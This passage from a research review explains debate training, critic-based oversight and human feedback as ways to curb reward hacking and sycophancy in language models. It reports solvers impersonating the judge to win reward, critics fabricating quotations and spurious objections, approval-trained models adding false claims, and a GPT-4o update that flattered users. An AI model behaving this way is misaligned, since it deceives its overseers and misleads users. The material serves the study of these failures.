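In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward only answers that match known solutions, to avoid rewarding shared mistakes. This limits their method to questions with an answer key, but it lets them test whether practice at debating helps beyond ordinary training on the same problems.

For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. A program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then presents one to the model as its own earlier answer and the other as a different agent's. The model must list the points of conflict, criticise them step by step, and either switch or defend its answer. Each reply and each of the eight original solutions earns +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the model learns to solve problems and settle disagreements at the same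 time.

The program puts the two solutions in random order, so the correct one is equally likely to appear as the model's own or as the peer's. A model that always keeps its answer, or always gives in, fails half the time, so it has to look at the content. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had shown that training needs this balance. In their teams of one strong and one weak model, the result of a discussion before training depended on which model spoke first. One-sided training left that dependence in place and hurt the team, but balanced training worked well whichever model spoke first.

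#### Giving debate a positive drift

Under the neutrality result of Choi and colleagues, agents that only count one another's answers gain nothing on average. Liu and colleagues add a term for what they call private critique, meaning the agent's own judgment of the arguments it has read. After each round, the agent adds weight to the answers its peers gave and some further weight according to its critique. Its expected belief in the right answer then changes by

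δ / (total weight after the round),

where δ is the critique weight that goes to the right answer, minus the amount that would go there if the agent just split it according to its existing belief.

The agent in the earlier example has a weight of 6 on the right answer, 4 on a wrong one, and four peers who are each right 60% of the time. If its critique adds a weight of 2, 1.6 of it on the right answer, then δ is 0.4, because splitting the 2 by belief would put 1.2 on the right answer. The total weight becomes 10 + 4 + 2 = 16, and the expected belief in the right answer rises by 0.4/16, from 60% to 62.5%. With the same δ, the next round adds 0.4/22, or 1.8 percentage points, and the one after that adds 1.4, because each new critique is a smaller share of the total weight.

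Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. If ρ is the correlation between answers, N agents are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents count as 2.8 when ρ is 0.2 and as only 1.5 when it is 0.6. The theory therefore predicts that debate helps in the first rounds and may do harm later. Apart from MATH500, the tests followed this pattern, both with and without the debate practice.

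#### What the measurements show

The researchers compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four mathematics tests. The single-answer figures come from a separate evaluation, so they are best compared only with one another.

| Model and training | One answer | Vote of five | Debate of five, one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
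| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with debate practice | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, with debate practice | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, with debate practice | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Training on debates made single answers 1.3 to 3.6 points more accurate, though some of this gain may come from the extra training involved. In one check, Qwen3-4B trained on debates for only 125 steps, which used fewer resources than 200 steps of ordinary training. Its debates were still 2.9 points more accurate, but a vote among its independent answers was 1.0 point less accurate. Debate training itself therefore seems to improve accuracy in debates, but its benefit to answers given without debate is less certain.

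After models were trained on debates, debate beat a vote among five answers by up to 4.9 points. But a debate of five agents produces ten answers, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among about ten. The average also gives three tests of 30 or 40 problems each the same weight as MATH500, which has 500. On MATH500, debate scored 0.2 points higher than the vote with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points lower with the 4-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME problems, a vote among 32 answers from the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.4%, compared with 37.9% for debate, though the vote used more answers.

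Liu and colleagues could not measure δ directly, but they counted how Qwen3-4B's agents changed their answers after a round of debate. With ordinary training, 5.3 answers in 100 changed from wrong to right and 3.3 from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.0. With debate practice, the figures were 9.4 and 2.2, a net gain of 7.2. A judge model also rated the agents' criticism higher with debate practice, at 3.7 out of 9 instead of 3.2, mostly because it was more specific and engaged better with the peer's argument. The score for correctness rose only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3.

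The drift is positive, as intended in the theory, but this isn't enough for debate to beat a vote. On MATH500, the trained agents changed 6.1 in 100 answers from wrong to right and 4.9 from right to wrong, yet the debate was still less accurate than the vote. Their answers had presumably become too similar, as the formula for correlated agents predicts.

A mistake can still spread between agents after this training, as happened on one MATH500 problem. The task was to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. Some agents invented a further question about the coefficient of k and answered 2. Over two rounds of debate, more agents switched to the wrong answer. Before any debate, wrong responses in this case study averaged about 7,100 tokens and correct ones 2,200. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, wrong reasoning crowds out short, correct reasoning in what the agents read.

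They also tested the mathematics-trained models on other subjects. On four sets of questions about everyday situations, medicine and people's preferences, debates among the trained agents averaged 73.8%, compared with 70.7% after ordinary training. Almost none of this gain came from the debates themselves, because a vote among the trained agents' first answers already scored 73.6%. When the agents summarised news articles, their summaries matched the reference versions less closely after each round of debate, whether or not the agents had been trained on debates.

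## Does an opposing critic stop a model from learning to mislead its judge?

The methods in the previous section trained a model towards a group's answer or a known solution. But many tasks have no known solution, and a group can agree on a mistake, so developers may let a judge supply the reward instead, as in RLAIF. This risks reward hacking. One proposed safeguard is to train an opponent that points out the model's mistakes to the judge. The judge decides the result, and the two agents don't have to agree as they would in a debate among equals.

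### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training agents to debate each other. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, a developer can use an agent's answer without running the debate.

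Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places, because each agent picks the strongest objection to the other's argument.

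The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In a small version of one of its examples, counting primes, Alice claims that there are 19 primes between 1 and 64. There are 18, but she has wrongly included 51. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many are in each half. She says 11 and 8. The true numbers are 11 and 7, so her opponent, Bob, challenges the upper half, and Alice has to divide that one too. Her numbers must add up, so her count for at least one half is always wrong. After six divisions, they are arguing only about whether 51 is prime, and the judge can check that it is 3 times 17. For a million numbers, about 20 divisions would be enough.

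Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with limited memory but may take an enormous amount of time. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where it can quickly check an answer once someone supplies the evidence. They call this an analogy because real debaters don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

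They also tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest agent and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, but on only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit.

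The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, so the judge could trust whatever evidence it saw. The judge must also be willing to change its mind. Irving and colleagues worry that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debater can then win through sycophancy, by telling the judge what it already thinks. They argue that debate would work if the judge were competent enough, but they don't know whether people are. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, note that debaters can also have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall.

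### Hidden information and the early results

Most early experiments tested whether debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let debaters quote from a passage that the judge couldn't read. The debates helped judges when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

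Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with a passage hidden from the judge. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind then tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. The judge could see everything relevant to these questions, and debate helped little or not at all.

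Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that debaters in the hidden-passage experiments helped partly by finding evidence for the judge, which is different from exposing bad reasoning. A judge looking for sycophancy can usually read the whole conversation, so the less encouraging results are probably more relevant.

These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The comparison can make debate look better than it is if the judge is too trusting. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes an AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge. They also trained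 Llama debaters to win, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but there was no such gain with consultancy. The judge again couldn't see the passage, and the researchers assigned a debater the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment doesn't show whether training improves a model's own answers.

### Training a solver against a critic

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested whether an opposing critic stops a model from learning to mislead its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems in two roles. The solver writes a solution, and the critic argues that it is wrong. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. The judge doesn't change during training and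 can solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver starts slightly below that rate but soon overtakes it, as future models might overtake the people or older models that supervise them.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to check whether the judge was being fooled.

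They measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let a be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts and d the right answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.63. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The share of all answers that the judge accepts would rise from 75% to 93%, while the MCC would fall to 0.25. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

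This is roughly what happened without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic. It did this about 90% of the time 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

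With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. The table compares the peaks on problems that weren't used in training.

| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

The critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

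of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. This percentage is less certain than the two-point gain, because only one run used the correct answers. If that run had peaked one point higher, the same gain would be 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%.

Keeping accuracy near its peak may matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

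Some of the delay in reward hacking may be due to slower training. To keep training stable, the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate when there was a critic. Only about half of each batch trained the solver's role, so the solver had less opportunity per step to learn how to fool the judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show whether slower training alone would have delayed reward hacking.

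The team also weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver then fooled the judge sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of this, and the solver was then nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, letting the solver reply made no difference.

### Why the critiques had to be short

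These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. In the main experiments, the researchers penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a word limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

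The critic didn't become honest under the limit either. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it earned more reward when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, sometimes in bold or capital letters. When the judge was weaker, the critic invented quotations and claimed the solver had misread the question.

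Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't see lying by the critic as a failure in itself. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so they mainly need that answer to be right. However, the same model was trained in both roles, so the model that answers users would also have practised misleading a judge. The study doesn't test whether this habit carries over to its answers.

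Another of the team's experiments bears on the claim that refuting a lie is easier. They trained only the critic, rewarding it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking or supporting the solution, and it improved slowly. Yet it learned to classify solutions reasonably well when trained to do so itself. So the model could learn to recognise a mistake but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

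*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that small errors in a judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what the model learns. It also shows that training agents as opponents can work less well than training them to cooperate.

### Rising accuracy with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) got different results from a similar experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on problems from MATH. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge into rejecting correct solutions by raising spurious objections. In the version where the solver could reply, the critic often called the solution correct at first, then called it wrong in its last message, when the solver could no longer answer.

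Accuracy can rise in this situation because training depends on how the rewards for different answers compare. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn four times as much reward on average, so the solver learns to prefer them. When the solver fools the judge, as it did at DeepMind without a critic, wrong answers can earn as much as right ones, and training then no longer favors right answers.

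Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much the models had left to learn. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems and was good at judging solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model trained on harder problems and still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions.

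That may be part of the explanation, but the length of the critiques could matter as much. A limit of 768 tokens allows more than 500 words, and DeepMind's critics fooled the judge when they had no length limit. Giving the critic the last word probably can't explain the difference alone, because DeepMind's critic had it too. Wells and colleagues also report their main results from a single random seed, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

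### When an untrained critic helps

Training a critic is expensive, so it would be useful to know whether an ordinary model with suitable instructions does as well. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) approximated training by selecting from many answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew n solutions at random and kept the one the judge liked best. With n = 1, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection. With n = 10, the chance is

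1 − (49/50)¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

A larger n thus puts more pressure on the solver to please the judge. On programming questions with no critic, this pressure raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that using critics not trained alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Selection only picks among answers to one question, while training can teach the solver a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge, and a critic that isn't trained with it can't adapt. But Gould and colleagues used only 28 questions and warn that their data can't rule out a small benefit from improving the critic.

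Elasky and colleagues studied when a single critique helps a judge. A stronger model proposed an answer and a weaker one judged it. The judge read either the proposer's defence alone (consultancy) or the defence and a response from a critic that could agree or disagree. They scored the judge on macro-F1, which weights identifying right and wrong answers equally. They also estimated how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

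| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from critic, in points | Judge checks for itself, without → with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
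| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairs where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. These judges resemble the sycophantic judges described earlier, which repeat a confident debater's answer without assessing it. Both conditions were met in the same three pairs, so the results don't show which matters more.

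With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation, because adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on programming. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening message, and later replies changed few verdicts.

Most of the improvement came from judges that stopped accepting wrong answers. This is the more useful kind of improvement when verdicts serve as rewards, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June, adds a mathematics test and describes the condition differently, as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

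### Sycophancy remains untested

Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that reward hacking can produce, but they tested only mathematics problems with definite answers, and no user stated an opinion. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sycophantic arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer, and they leave sycophancy for future work.

If a model takes the user's side in a quarrel, a critic might help by telling the judge that the model has ignored the other person's reasons. But this works only if the judge gives those reasons more weight than pleasing the user. If the judge prefers flattering answers even when the critic objects to the flattery, the critic won't be rewarded for that objection and will learn to make others.

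None of these debate-training experiments measured sycophancy. The closest work is a Google DeepMind study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), which trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue well about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, using five ethical theories such as utilitarianism. For each combination of dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and the better ones earned more reward. The arguments competed, but no opponent answered them or exposed their flaws.

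The training made the model more decisive. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in hard moral choices, it changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. Its sycophancy barely changed. When everyday advice posts were told from both perspectives, it sided with the storyteller both times in 44.0% of cases, down from 45.3%. It accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%, and rescoring the answers with a larger model also showed an increase. Its accuracy on a test about the morals of fables, which has reference answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

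De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got a bigger reduction in sycophancy without any training. When they showed the original model four carefully chosen examples, it sided with the storyteller from both perspectives 26.8% of the time. But it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

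## When does feedback from people make models more sycophantic?

In the debate experiments, a model judged the answers. RLHF relies on people's judgments, and people may choose the answer that is right or the one they like better, which are often the same. When they differ, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly, and training then teaches the language model to agree.

### How a small preference grows in training

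Suppose a user claims that 51 is prime, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Before RLHF, it agrees 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two replies prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier and they don't check the arithmetic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training responds to such a preference. The usual kind of reward model turns the 60% into a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for agreeing. Training then seeks higher rewards without moving too far from the original model. With only two replies, their general formula comes down to

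odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (0.6/0.4)^β,

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If β is 3, they rise to 0.25 × 1.5³ ≈ 0.84, so the model now agrees 46% of the time. The table gives the share of replies that agree with the user, for three different groups of raters.

| β | Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | 50% of the time | 40% of the time |
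| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 20% | 7% |
| 5 | 65% | 20% | 3% |

With strong training, the model gives the agreeable reply more often than the raters chose it. But if the raters choose the agreeable reply only 40% of the time, the same training nearly eliminates such replies. Raters can therefore make many mistakes and still reduce sycophancy, as long as they favour the correction more than half the time.

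When a model can write many different replies, as real models can, the strength of each preference matters too. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeable reply is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average even though raters preferred agreement in most pairs.

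The result also depends on how sycophantic the model was before training. If it agreed that 51 is prime in only 1 of 1,000 replies, the strongest training in the table would raise that rate to less than 1%. This may partly explain why current models rarely agree with users who get simple facts wrong.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They used many factual questions on which the user held a false belief, and had a model write 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed earned a higher average reward. They then had another model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. The more replies they chose from, the more often the chosen reply was sycophantic on the questions where agreeing had earned a higher average reward, and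 the less often it was on the rest.

The average rate of agreement can hide this split. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time on 35% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. With β at 5, the model's overall rate of agreement rises only from 20% to 25%, but its rate on the first group more than triples.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first careful study of whether human preferences reward sycophancy. The researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies in which people had marked the more helpful one. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the chance that people preferred a reply. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed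 the chance by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

They also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human judgments, scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the persuasive replies, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts, while the plain correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

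People usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. So some probably chose the sycophantic reply because they couldn't tell it was wrong, rather than to please anyone.

Cheng and colleagues, who ran the *Science* study described at the start, have also examined social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in four datasets, the replies people preferred were slightly more socially sycophantic than those they rejected.

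Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, asked whether people also reward agreement when the user is wrong. They used a model to grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was sound. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
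| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Sound factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed moral claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right, so it often reflects a preference for correct answers. Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two models' replies, is a clear exception, with the strongest preference for agreement on moral claims that the grader considered wrong. In HH-RLHF, paid workers choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment draws on people in five countries to capture diverse values. The datasets also contain different questions and replies, so the method of collecting votes may explain only part of the difference.

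Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback rewards sycophancy most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. If that person holds a misconception, they will think a reply that repeats it is correct. Independent raters are less likely to share the mistake. This is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test it.

### Feedback that reduced sycophancy

Preference training doesn't always make models more sycophantic, even when the reward model has some bias towards agreement. Sharma and colleagues had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 replies to each prompt and used Claude 2's reward model to pick one. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply was less likely to adopt an answer the user had suggested or repeat the user's mistake about who had written a poem.

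However, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on arguments they liked when Anthropic trained it by reinforcement learning with that reward model. The same reward can therefore have different effects depending on the training method and the prompts. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3), with separate tests for abandoning correct answers, agreeing with the user's opinions and social sycophancy. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, by an average of 3.6 points, and left one unchanged. Tülu 3, for example, abandoned correct answers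 less often after preference training (45.1%, down from 50.9%) but agreed with users' opinions more often (92.0%, up from 84.8%).

Most of the sycophancy was already there before preference training, which is consistent with what Kumarappan and Mujoo found for deference to peers. In the stage just before preference training, a model learns to imitate example replies. Yang and colleagues estimate that their three models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in that stage as in preference training. Human preferences may still have contributed, because many of the example replies were written by larger models that had been through preference training themselves and may have passed on habits they learned from people's ratings.

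The results also don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because developers of open models often use another model to choose the preferred reply. Yang and colleagues had linked a pattern inside each model to sycophancy. In a preliminary check, they measured how strongly texts from a Stanford dataset of human preferences activated that pattern. These texts activated it less than the models' own training data from either stage did.

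### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known case of feedback going wrong, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

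OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

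OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but a made-up example shows how giving the thumbs signal more weight can make an agreeable reply score higher than a correction. Suppose the main signal scores the correction one point above the agreeable reply, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable reply 1.5 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total reward, the correction scores higher by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 points. At 50%, the agreeable reply scores higher by the same amount.

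OpenAI's standard automated tests generally looked good before the release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial couldn't reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

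On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the model. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

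OpenAI's account is an early self-assessment, and it doesn't separate the thumbs signal's effect from that of the other changes. In a comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe went further than the company and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The *Science* study helps explain why users may reward advice that harms them. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who consulted an agreeable model about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred the agreeable model. Users in this position may give a reply a thumbs-up long before they find out whether the advice was good.

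### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models purely to win approval. A model turned real descriptions of electronic products into sales pitches, real biographies of political candidates into campaign statements, or real news articles into social media posts.

For each one, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both messages and chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to write more like the message most of the audience preferred. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

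The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then compared them with their untrained versions on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims about the product or the news. The table shows the results for text feedback as percentages.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Messages with false claims, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 |
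| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one pitch for a watch case, the trained model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description did not mention silicone. For both models, populist rhetoric also increased in the election messages, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in the social media posts.

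The paper's summary gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them look larger. For example, the "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

False claims don't seem to be simply a side effect of winning. Qwen made more of them in its sales pitches while winning barely half its contests, and Llama won more readers on social media while making fewer. The study also has no control in which a model trains on randomly chosen messages, so some of the increase could come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience likes.

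The simulated audience's choices are based only on the two messages, without outside information about the product or experience of earlier misleading pitches. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications. In one check, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This suggests that the pitches also appeal to people, but it doesn't show that people would tolerate false claims once they discovered them.

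The harms depended partly on how the researchers described the audience. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, populism and misleading sales pitches again increased, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. But false claims in election messages didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, even though the models received at least as much approval as before.

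### Rewarding the right answer or the liked one

These cases suggest that the source of feedback, a person or a model, matters less than whether the feedback rewards correct answers or pleasing ones. Sharma and colleagues showed this by changing only the criterion their reward model applied. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, and the same reward model then chose less sycophantic replies.

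A judge that knows the truth helps even more. In another test, researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and had different judges pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model still picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the replies in those cases was truthful.

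Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect when a model gave the feedback. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a version whose judge's rules played down those values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

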